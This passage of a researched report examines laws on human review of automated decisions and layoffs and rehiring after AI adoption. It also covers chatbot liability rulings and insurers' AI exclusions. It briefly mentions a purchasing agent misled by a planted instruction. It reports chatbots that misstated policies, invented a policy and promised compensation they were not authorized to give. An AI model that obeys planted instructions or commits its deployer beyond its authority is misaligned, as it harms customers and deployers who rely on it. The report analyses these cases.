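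The penalty is up to $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour and costs the employer $60, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a $500 penalty is above 12%. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but workers can't sue under it. Workers also may not know to complain, because the employer only has to tell them after the decision that it relied primarily on an automated system, and an employer that denies having done so will send no notice. Governor Gavin Newsom previously vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required advance notice.

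California's privacy rules contain a separate test, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rules apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, when software makes a significant decision without "human involvement". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

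### A dismissal approved in ten seconds

Suppose a manager at a delivery company sees that a courier has scored 31 out of 100 and that the software recommends dismissal. The manager clicks "approve" ten seconds later without opening anything else. The table assumes that each law covers the courier and is in force.

| Law | What the outcome depends on | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the manager's part was more than a token gesture | The decision was solely automated, so the company needs one of the three exceptions |
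| Platform Work Directive | Whether a human being made the decision | Doubtful, but the courier can demand reasons and a review either way |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Whether the score materially influenced the decision | Presumed, with no evidence to rebut it, so the courier is owed an explanation and perhaps a review |
| California, SB 947 | Whether a person corroborated the score | Nobody did, so the company may not use it |
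| California privacy rules | Whether a person analyzed the score and other relevant information | There was no human involvement, so the rules on automated decisions apply |

The click by itself probably satisfies none of these laws, with the possible exception of the directive's requirement for a human decision. (The EU AI Act wouldn't settle the case, since it requires oversight of such a system but generally not a review of each output.)

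If the manager instead spends ten minutes reading the app's log, that could be enough for SB 947, on CDF Labor Law's reading. In Colorado the company would have to argue that the log counts as substantial information other than the output, and that argument is less certain to succeed. European authorities would ask whether the manager had considered all the relevant data, which surely includes the restaurant's delays. California may therefore accept the least demanding review, even though it imposes the most severe consequence when a review fails, a ban on using the score.

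Proving any of this requires records. A time log showing that a manager spent ten seconds on a case is good evidence that the manager did not review it properly. Ten minutes on the log is only weak evidence of a proper review, because anyone can leave a file open. None of these laws requires deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, although they could do so by planting errors.

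### Disclosing AI's part in layoffs

These tests concern decisions about individuals. When a board replaces 200 claims handlers with software, people have clearly made the decision. States have mostly responded to such decisions by requiring disclosure.

Connecticut now has such a rule, as do New York and California. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. Giella says the duty also covers other technological changes, which makes it harder for an employer to avoid by calling its software something else. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. House members introduced their own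 version in June.

An employer decides for itself whether AI caused a layoff, which is debatable when it cuts staff in anticipation of AI. The employer can still go ahead with the layoffs after an honest disclosure, but the disclosure would give researchers a list of companies to revisit a year later to see whether AI was doing the work of the people laid off.

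## Do organizations bring people back when automation fails?

Some organizations bring people back, but the best-known reversals were small. Surveys suggest that most employers that cut jobs because of AI have not restored them. The evidence so far comes from a few well-publicized companies and surveys of uneven quality, though disclosure laws may eventually make a proper count possible.

### Klarna's chatbot

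In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected the bot to improve its profit by $40 million.

The figure of 700 was an estimate of workload, but many later accounts reported it as a number of dismissals, including Chum (2026) in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers"). Klarna did lay off about 700 people in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the matching numbers probably caused the confusion. After it introduced the chatbot, Klarna shrank mainly by not replacing people who left.

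It is also hard to tell from the estimate how difficult the chats were. It implies that each agent would have handled about 3,300 chats a month, or roughly 150 per working day. People could keep that up only if many chats were very short or they handled several at once. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the bot in 2024 and found that it accurately recited Klarna's documentation and quickly passed customers to human support.

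In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes the pilot program behind this promise, which then had two agents. Its freelance agents would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, and some might be Klarna customers. Outside the pilot, Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and it called itself "very much still AI-first".

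Klarna adjusted its approach but kept the bot on its existing work, and in November 2025 it put the bot's output at the equivalent of 853 agents. A year later, *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people for complex and sensitive cases. In the review rule's terms, Klarna seems to have decided that in a minority of cases D, the damage done by a bad answer, was larger than it had assumed, and it assigned more skilled people to those cases.

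### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's four biggest banks, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

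In August the bank backed down. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. It apologized and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. Even if the bank counted correctly, 2,000 calls a week across 45 jobs is only about nine calls per person per working day. The bot could have replaced 45 people's work only if each call lasted most of an hour. The bot could also have taken 2,000 calls a week while total calls kept rising for other reasons. In that case, both sides were reporting accurately and the bank still needed its staff.

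The reversal covered less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact center staff, and the bank later cut jobs elsewhere. It cut about 300 jobs early in 2026, 176 technology and engineering roles in July and another 172 technology roles in September. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) gives the union's total for the year as more than 1,000. The bank says over 500 of the people affected have moved into other roles, and it has announced a $90 million retraining program.

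These later cuts don't show that the bank repeated its mistake. Many were in technology teams, and the bank attributes the changes to customer needs and ways of working as well as technology. The union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. In November a parliamentary committee called the heads of all four big banks to a two-day hearing. AI and offshoring were likely to take up much of it, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

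### Who made them change course?

Klarna acted because it bears much of the damage from poor chat service, since its customers can pay another way. Even so, it took 15 months after announcing the bot's success to admit the problem publicly, partly because its managers had been judging the system mainly by cost.

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks. Its staff could see the phone queues, and their union could make the bank defend its claims before a tribunal. Managers might eventually have reached the same conclusion from the overtime bills, but by then many of the 45 people would probably have left.

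The union's method has a limit, because the dispute was about whether the bank still needed people to do the work. If the bot had handled the calls but given worse answers, the bank would have had a much stronger case that the jobs were redundant. Customers who get bad answers can take their business elsewhere if they have an alternative. Job applicants wrongly rejected by screening software have neither remedy, since no union represents them against an employer they have never worked for.

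Visible mistakes can also lead an organization to abandon automation. McDonald's tried AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years, then dropped it. Ivanova recalls that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Ford's correction was more like Klarna's. Hong reports that Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June 2026 after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. The company kept using AI and says it has helped improve quality.

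### Cuts that were not reversed

Salesforce made much larger cuts in customer support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped the company reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses, so Benioff had an interest in promoting them. His figures also don't show how customers fared or whether the company later refilled the jobs.

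Block has fared better. It rehired only a handful of the people it laid off in February 2026 and was still growing in the third quarter. But that was less than a year after the layoffs, so Block may still have cut too deeply.

### How common is rehiring?

Several surveys have asked about rehiring, but they asked different people different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
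| Robert Half, US, July 2026 | Hiring managers whose organizations had cut positions because of AI | 32% had to reinstate the same or similar roles |
| Canadian survey | Hiring managers who had cut positions after adopting AI | 34% had to add the same or very similar roles back |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Business leaders who had made job cuts because of AI | 55% said it was the wrong decision |
| SHL, US and UK, June and July 2026 | Employed adults | 16% said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back |

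The Robert Half and Canadian figures are similar, and TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites an earlier Robert Half figure of 29%. Roughly a third of employers that cut jobs because of AI seem to have restored some of them. The share of jobs restored could be much lower, because these surveys count a company that restores one job out of 200 the same as one that restores them all. Robert Half is a recruitment firm, so it benefits when employers believe they need people.

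Managers did not always blame the AI when they restored a role. In the July survey, 40% cited institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, and 38% had needed more human oversight and quality control than they expected. But 39% cited growing demand, which can lead a company to restore a role even if it has found nothing wrong with the AI.

The Orgvue result, reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, measures regret, and leaders can regret cuts without rehiring anyone. Only 39% of the business leaders surveyed had made cuts because of AI, so those who regretted them amount to about a fifth of all respondents.

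SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that SHL, a talent assessment company, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 of them in the United States. Among the US respondents, 19.1% said they had lost their job to AI and been asked to return. This result is hard to believe because, applied to everyone employed in the country, it would mean about 30 million people, more than 150 times the number of job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026.

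Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main cause in their own words. In early 2026, only 1% named AI. Gallup surveyed only people still out of work, while SHL surveyed only people with jobs, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap. Some of SHL's respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced.

Two widely quoted figures are forecasts, not counts of actual rehiring. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester, another research firm, expects employers to quietly reverse half of AI layoffs, using offshore or lower-paid staff. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced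 staff because of AI.

### Why the reported cases mislead

Journalists are more likely to cover a company that boasted about AI and then changed its mind than one whose claims-processing software has worked adequately for three years. Suppose 100 companies automate a function and 20 later bring people back. If the press covers half of those reversals and a tenth of the other 80 cases, readers will hear about 10 reversals and 8 lasting automations. They may conclude that automation usually fails, although it lasted at four out of five companies.

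Other biases hide failures. A company that refills jobs under new titles or in another country has no reason to announce it. A company that has stopped checking its software's output may not know about its errors. Commonwealth Bank's error became public because the staff had a union. Workers without one may see the same problem and have nobody to report it to.

Some reported cases may have had little to do with AI. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, describes a Resume.org survey in which 59% of 1,000 hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. If such a company hires again when business improves, its AI will appear to have failed. Gartner thinks broader economic conditions, not just automation, influenced most of the recent cuts.

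The well-known cases are more useful for showing how corrections happen than for estimating how often they do. Details can change as the stories spread. Information Age wrote in 2025 that Klarna had "rehired" some of its customer service staff, but the program Klarna described involved new freelance agents.

### Can people still do the work?

Bringing people back helps only if they can still do the job, or if the employer can find others who can. This was easy at Commonwealth Bank, where the 45 workers could stay in their roles. It may be much harder after software has done nearly all the work for several years.

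*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an employer that needs people to take over when its AI fails. It cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% before they routinely used it to 22.4% afterwards. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the decline.

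In the model, the AI fails in a share π of cases, and the worker then does the task alone. The employer chooses h, the share of the work that goes through the worker even when the AI could do it. A worker who leaves tasks to the AI forgets at a rate γ, while one who stays involved learns from its failures at a rate φ. Leaving out the factors that affect both equally, the worker loses γ(1 − h) of skill and gains φπh. Skill stays constant when these are equal:

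φπh = γ(1 − h)

Solving for h gives the share of cases that people must work to keep their skill:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, π falls and the required share rises. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.02 and φ is 0.5. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people need to work 29% of cases to keep their skill. If it fails in 1%, they need to work 80%, because failures then give them very little practice.

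*The Institutional Window* applies the formula to five occupations and gets required shares of 75% to 92%, with radiology the highest. It assumes much faster forgetting, with γ between 0.30 and 0.55, but those values are also rough estimates.

The formula's weakest assumption is that people learn only from failures. A claims handler who works through a file and finds that the AI was right also gets some practice. *The Institutional Window* includes a version of the formula that allows for this, and the table shows the results for the example.

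| AI failure rate | Required share if only failures teach | If checking a correct output teaches a tenth as much | If it teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 17% | 7% |
| 5% | 44% | 22% | 7% |
| 1% | 80% | 27% | 7% |

When people forget slowly, learning even a little from correct outputs removes most of the problem. But a reviewer who approves a file at a glance learns nothing from it. So a reviewer's effort, which determines how many errors they catch today, probably also affects whether they could take over the work next year. Nobody has measured how much people learn from checking correct outputs, and *The Institutional Window* calls this the most valuable parameter to estimate.

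### Will employers pay to keep the skill?

When the AI does a task better than people do, each case people handle lowers output. An employer in the model accepts this loss only to have a fallback. Singh and colleagues prove that if the employer expects the AI to fail less often in future, it will involve people less now, or at most as much as before. So people need more practice as AI improves, while the employer has less reason to provide it.

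This can be a sensible choice. If the AI fails once in a thousand cases and each failure costs 50 euros, an employer shouldn't spend much preparing for it. But the model treats failures as occasional and separate. An employer can also lose a whole system at once, for instance if the developer withdraws it or a regulator orders the employer to stop using it. The employer would then need people who could do all the work.

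Employers are also likely to overlook the loss of skill when they decide what to automate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that standard cost-benefit analysis omits the erosion of tacit knowledge. The paper describes a proposed procedure that puts a price on this loss and sometimes recommends keeping a role that the standard analysis would favor automating.

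A small reserve might be affordable, because the required share of manual work applies to each worker's own caseload, not to all of the employer's cases. An insurer that once had 100 claims handlers could keep five and have each work 80% of a normal caseload by hand, or only 4% of all its claims in total. Five people could not replace the software if it failed completely, but they could handle the worst cases and train new staff.

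Employers can also create opportunities to practice. Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before workers get access to AI, and rules that make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Shell, for example, has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Employers could also plant errors for workers to find. If planted errors taught as much as real ones, planting enough to raise the failures workers meet from 1% to 10% of cases would cut the required share in the example from 80% to 29%.

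Competition for workers may increase or reduce employers' investment in skills. Singh and colleagues show that when people choose jobs partly for the skills they will build, an employer may keep its more skilled workers involved to attract them. When workers respond only weakly to differences in how much skill jobs build, employers invest less in skills than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit.

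An employer that has kept no reserve must hire from outside, and what it pays depends on how scarce the skill has become. In SHL's survey, 51% of those who said an employer had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. Forrester expects many employers to pay less than before. Pay could rise for some roles and fall for others, since a company can train a new chat agent fairly quickly, while Ford wanted engineers with decades of design experience.

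## Does the deployer pay when its AI makes a mistake?

A deployer that must compensate the people its AI harms bears more of the damage, so liability raises b in the review rule. At the hypothetical claims desk, the insurer would keep its reviewers if it bore two-thirds of the damage instead of half, which would happen if just over a third of the wronged claimants recovered their whole loss. (Statutory fines and lost customers also cost a deployer money, but neither compensates the victim.)

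Courts have mostly held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. It is less clear whether a company must honor a deal its AI agrees to, and few victims reach court.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, then asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

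The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many accounts present his paraphrase as the airline's own claim. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a bot.

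The rest of the decision applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not. Customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees, 15 months after Moffatt first asked for the refund.

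Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could let a company disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's answers.

### Later rulings on what chatbots say

In May 2026 a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, examined the question more thoroughly. Aesthetify offers beauty treatments by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. It then gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists.

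According to the judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. It also argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only material from Aesthetify, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The court rejected these arguments. After the complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it controlled the chatbot and could have tested it for such an obvious question before launch. The court also held the company responsible for its contractor's work.

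Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They did not decide whether a user who provokes a false answer with a leading question could rely on that answer.

Aesthetify must stop making the claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros per violation, and it must pay 260 euros toward the cost of the warning letter. It may still appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision by June and suggests that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault). That fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found a lack of care but never specified how much would have been enough.

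Other German courts have ruled on false statements about third parties. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes a similar ruling against Google in Munich.

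A Chinese court decided the other way in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and the system invented a campus. When Liang objected, the system promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, Sixth Tone reported. Liang sued and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise and that its developer had not authorized it to make one. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the Chinese approach as fault-based and pragmatic about accuracy.

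The Hangzhou and Air Canada decisions can be reconciled because the two chatbots were answering different kinds of questions. Liang asked a general assistant about a university that the assistant's deployer did not run. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund policy to a customer about to buy a ticket. A deployer can check a chatbot's answers about the deployer's own policies much more easily than its answers about other organizations.

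### Can an AI agent commit a company to a deal?

Moffatt won damages for a misleading statement, which is different from holding a company to a contract. Under apparent authority, a company must honor an agent's deal if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent was authorized to make it.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot offered a customer an 80% discount on a large order. The owner canceled the order and returned the deposit. A customer offered a discount that large would struggle to show that they reasonably believed it was genuine. Robert Brown, an American homeowner, may have a better argument. According to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Brown asked a warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000 instead of a repair, and it agreed. Brown says the contract allowed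 cash payments, so the offer was at least plausible.

American courts have given little guidance so far. In December 2024 a federal magistrate judge rejected a claim based on a chatbot's assurances because of the facts of that case, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) concludes that such a claim might succeed on different facts. According to an article on Mondaq, courts will first have to establish who acted and whether the company authorized the transaction.

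The same question would apply to the purchasing agent that overpaid because of a planted instruction. An innocent supplier can argue that the deployer led suppliers to trust the agent's orders by giving it a purchasing account. If that argument succeeds, the deployer pays for the mistake even if no victim sues, so it has good reason to review large orders.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which would make a company responsible for its AI agents as it is for contracts its human agents sign. California adopted part of that idea in a 2025 law, AB 316. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault.

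There is less law on agents that deal with another company's website. A US appeals court ruling makes it harder for retailers to bring computer-access claims over an agent that works through a customer's own account and device (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Retailers can still bring contract or tort claims.

### Mobley v. Workday

When a deployer buys its AI, the victim may be able to sue the vendor as well. The leading American case is against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

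Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. Its software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this reasoning against the objection that an agent normally works under someone's control, while an employer can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang answers that an employer needs only the right to control the work, which it keeps because it can reconfigure the software, audit it, overrule it or cancel the contract. Chang adds that the theory rests on the statute and the common law, so it still holds even though the US government withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025.

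Chang's argument is about the vendor, but it also weakens an employer's excuse that it had no control over the software. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, including those of people who neither lived nor applied for jobs in the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday ran its screening from there. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be.

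No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions. In its filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" and argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

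If Workday is right that recruiters made the decisions, responsibility falls on the employers. *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, by the law firm Smith Gambrell Russell, notes that the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. It warns employers that they could face claims, as well as disputes with vendors over who pays.

Sharing liability with a vendor can weaken the employer's reason to check for errors. In the earlier hiring example, a 5-euro review saved applicants 30 euros but the employer only 1.50. The employer would pay for the review if it expected to compensate applicants for at least 12% or so of their losses. If the vendor paid half of every award, that threshold would rise to about 23%. But the vendor can improve the tool for every customer at once, which may prevent more errors than one employer's recruiters could.

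### Contracts that return the loss to the buyer

The contract between vendor and deployer often determines who pays. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Suppose an employer pays $72,000 a year for AI that handles claims, and a fault in it costs the employer $500,000. Under such a cap, the vendor pays at most $72,000 and the employer bears at least $428,000 of the loss.

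A cap like this gives the deployer a stronger reason to keep reviewers but gives the vendor less reason to reduce the error rate. That division makes some sense for errors that only the deployer can catch, such as a chatbot misquoting the deployer's refund policy, but less for a flaw inside the model, which the deployer can't see or fix.

Goryachev reports that large buyers now ask for audit trails, kill switches and advance notice of model changes. Duane Morris's lawyers tell employers to check the vendor's warranties and its promises to cover their losses. A ten-person firm that accepts a vendor's terms online usually can't negotiate any of this.

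### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was careful. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The maker can't use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

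The directive mostly helps people sue the company that built the system, though a deployer can count as the maker if it puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could therefore use it, but a passenger in Moffatt's position or a job applicant wrongly rejected by software could not.

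Those people have to sue the deployer under national law, usually by proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a deployer's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

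National law still offers several routes to liability. *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* ("Artificial intelligence meets the Medical Device Regulation"), a slide deck by the German lawyer van Hövell (2026), lists liability for breaching a protective law separately from product liability. A court might treat some of the AI Act's duties for deployers as protective laws. The slides date from June 2026, when Germany's bill to modernize its product liability law was still a draft.

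### Why most victims never sue

Moffatt pursued Air Canada for more than a year over a few hundred dollars, and most people would have given up. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong advice, costing each of them 650 euros. Only ten pursue a claim, and all ten win their money back. The company then pays 6,500 euros in compensation for 650,000 euros of damage, or 1%.

Other losses are smaller still. In April 2025 a support bot at the coding company Cursor told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The policy did not exist, but a developer who canceled over it would have had little to sue for.

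Rejected job applicants may have lost far more but often can't show that software was responsible. Even in *Mobley*, after nearly four years, the two sides still dispute whether Workday's AI scored most of the people who joined the case. If Judge Lin breaks up the group, its members would have to sue separately, and few are likely to over one rejection among many.

The Hamm case shows a way around some of these problems, because a consumer organization could sue without finding a customer who had lost money. A possible fine of up to 250,000 euros gives Aesthetify a strong reason to check its chatbot, but the fine would not compensate any customers.

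The total number of AI lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in an Insurance Journal article. The data came from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, according to Carrier Management's version of the same article. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, so the total is a poor guide to how often deployers pay for their AI's mistakes.

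### What insurers have begun to exclude

Most businesses insure themselves against lawsuits. Ordinary liability policies may cover harm from AI because they don't mention it, which insurers call silent coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a broader one, known as the "absolute" exclusion.

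| Exclusion | Type of policy | AI-related claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, fiduciary | Almost any claim involving the use, deployment or development of AI |

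"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so an American company in Google's position in Munich could lose its cover under CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. None of the three Verisk forms would have affected Air Canada, because Moffatt's loss was purely financial and general liability policies don't normally cover that. Companies insure against bad advice with professional errors policies, where Berkley's exclusion applies.

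According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but an insurer and its customer could disagree over whether an applicant's score is a "response".

Berkley's wording also excludes claims about a company's AI policies and about its failure to detect AI-generated content from third parties. The exclusion would apply if shareholders sued directors for failing to supervise an AI system.

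### How many policies contain these exclusions?

Nobody seems to know how many insurers are adopting Verisk's exclusions, including Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption and told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing Verisk's forms with state regulators, as they generally do before using new wording. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but Testudo benefits if companies believe that their existing cover is about to disappear.

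Insurers can also file exclusions as a precaution. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG had filed generative AI exclusions but had no plans to use them. Other insurers were limiting their cover without removing it. QBE offered some cover for fines under the EU AI Act but capped it at 2.5% of the policy's limit, and Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not incidents that affect many customers at once. It is too early to call this a retreat from AI risk because there are so few figures on actual policies.

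McMullin sees reasons for insurers not to exclude AI, since a policy without AI cover is unattractive to a business that uses AI everywhere. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Testudo's own policy covers financial loss from AI errors, as well as injury, property damage, defamation, infringement and data leaks. It is for companies that use a vendor's generative AI, not those that develop or customize models. Munich Re and Armilla also sell AI cover.

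Testudo promises not to burden customers with invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes the policy easier to buy. But an insurer that doesn't look closely at how its customers check their AI can't easily charge less to companies that check it well.

### Will uninsured deployers take more care?

One prediction is that if exclusions spread, deployers will keep more human review because they will have to pay for mistakes themselves. The other is that they will carry on as before, and victims will go unpaid when a company can't afford the damages.

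Both can be right, for different companies. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 5 million euros of damage, for which its deployer would be fully liable. Human checks costing 2,000 euros a year would prevent 60% of these accidents, reducing the expected damage to everyone combined by 3,000 euros a year. The table assumes that insurers set premiums equal to the damage they expect to pay for.

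| Deployer | What the checks save it per year | Does it pay for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with 10 million euros in assets | €3,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with 500,000 euros in assets | €300 | No |
| Insured, at the same premium with or without checks | €0 | No |
| Insured, at a lower premium with checks | €3,000 | Yes |

An insurance exclusion makes the large company more careful if its old premium didn't depend on whether it ran the checks. If running them already lowered the premium, the company would have kept them anyway. The small company skips the checks because it can't lose more than it owns, and a victim with a 5-million-euro loss would recover at most 500,000 euros.

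The small company also has little reason to buy special AI insurance. Without checks, the premium would be 5,000 euros a year, but the company expects to lose an average of only 500 euros a year of its own assets. It would probably buy the insurance only if a law or a large customer required it, much as drivers must have insurance to protect the people they might hit.

Insurers' records could show which effect is larger. Policies renew at different times of year, so researchers could compare companies whose renewal had just added an exclusion with similar companies that had not yet renewed. If the first prediction is right, companies that lose their cover should add reviewers and make fewer errors. If the second is right, their errors should continue at the same rate while more court awards go unpaid.

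Lawyers are less likely to sue a small company with no insurance, so claims could fall even if the AI made as many mistakes as before. Researchers would therefore need error rates from the deployers as well as a count of claims. Courts have not yet settled what the exclusions mean. McMullin knew of no leading case, and expects the first disputes to be over policies that cover professional errors and those that cover directors and officers.

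## Can internal approval restrain automation? The example of banks

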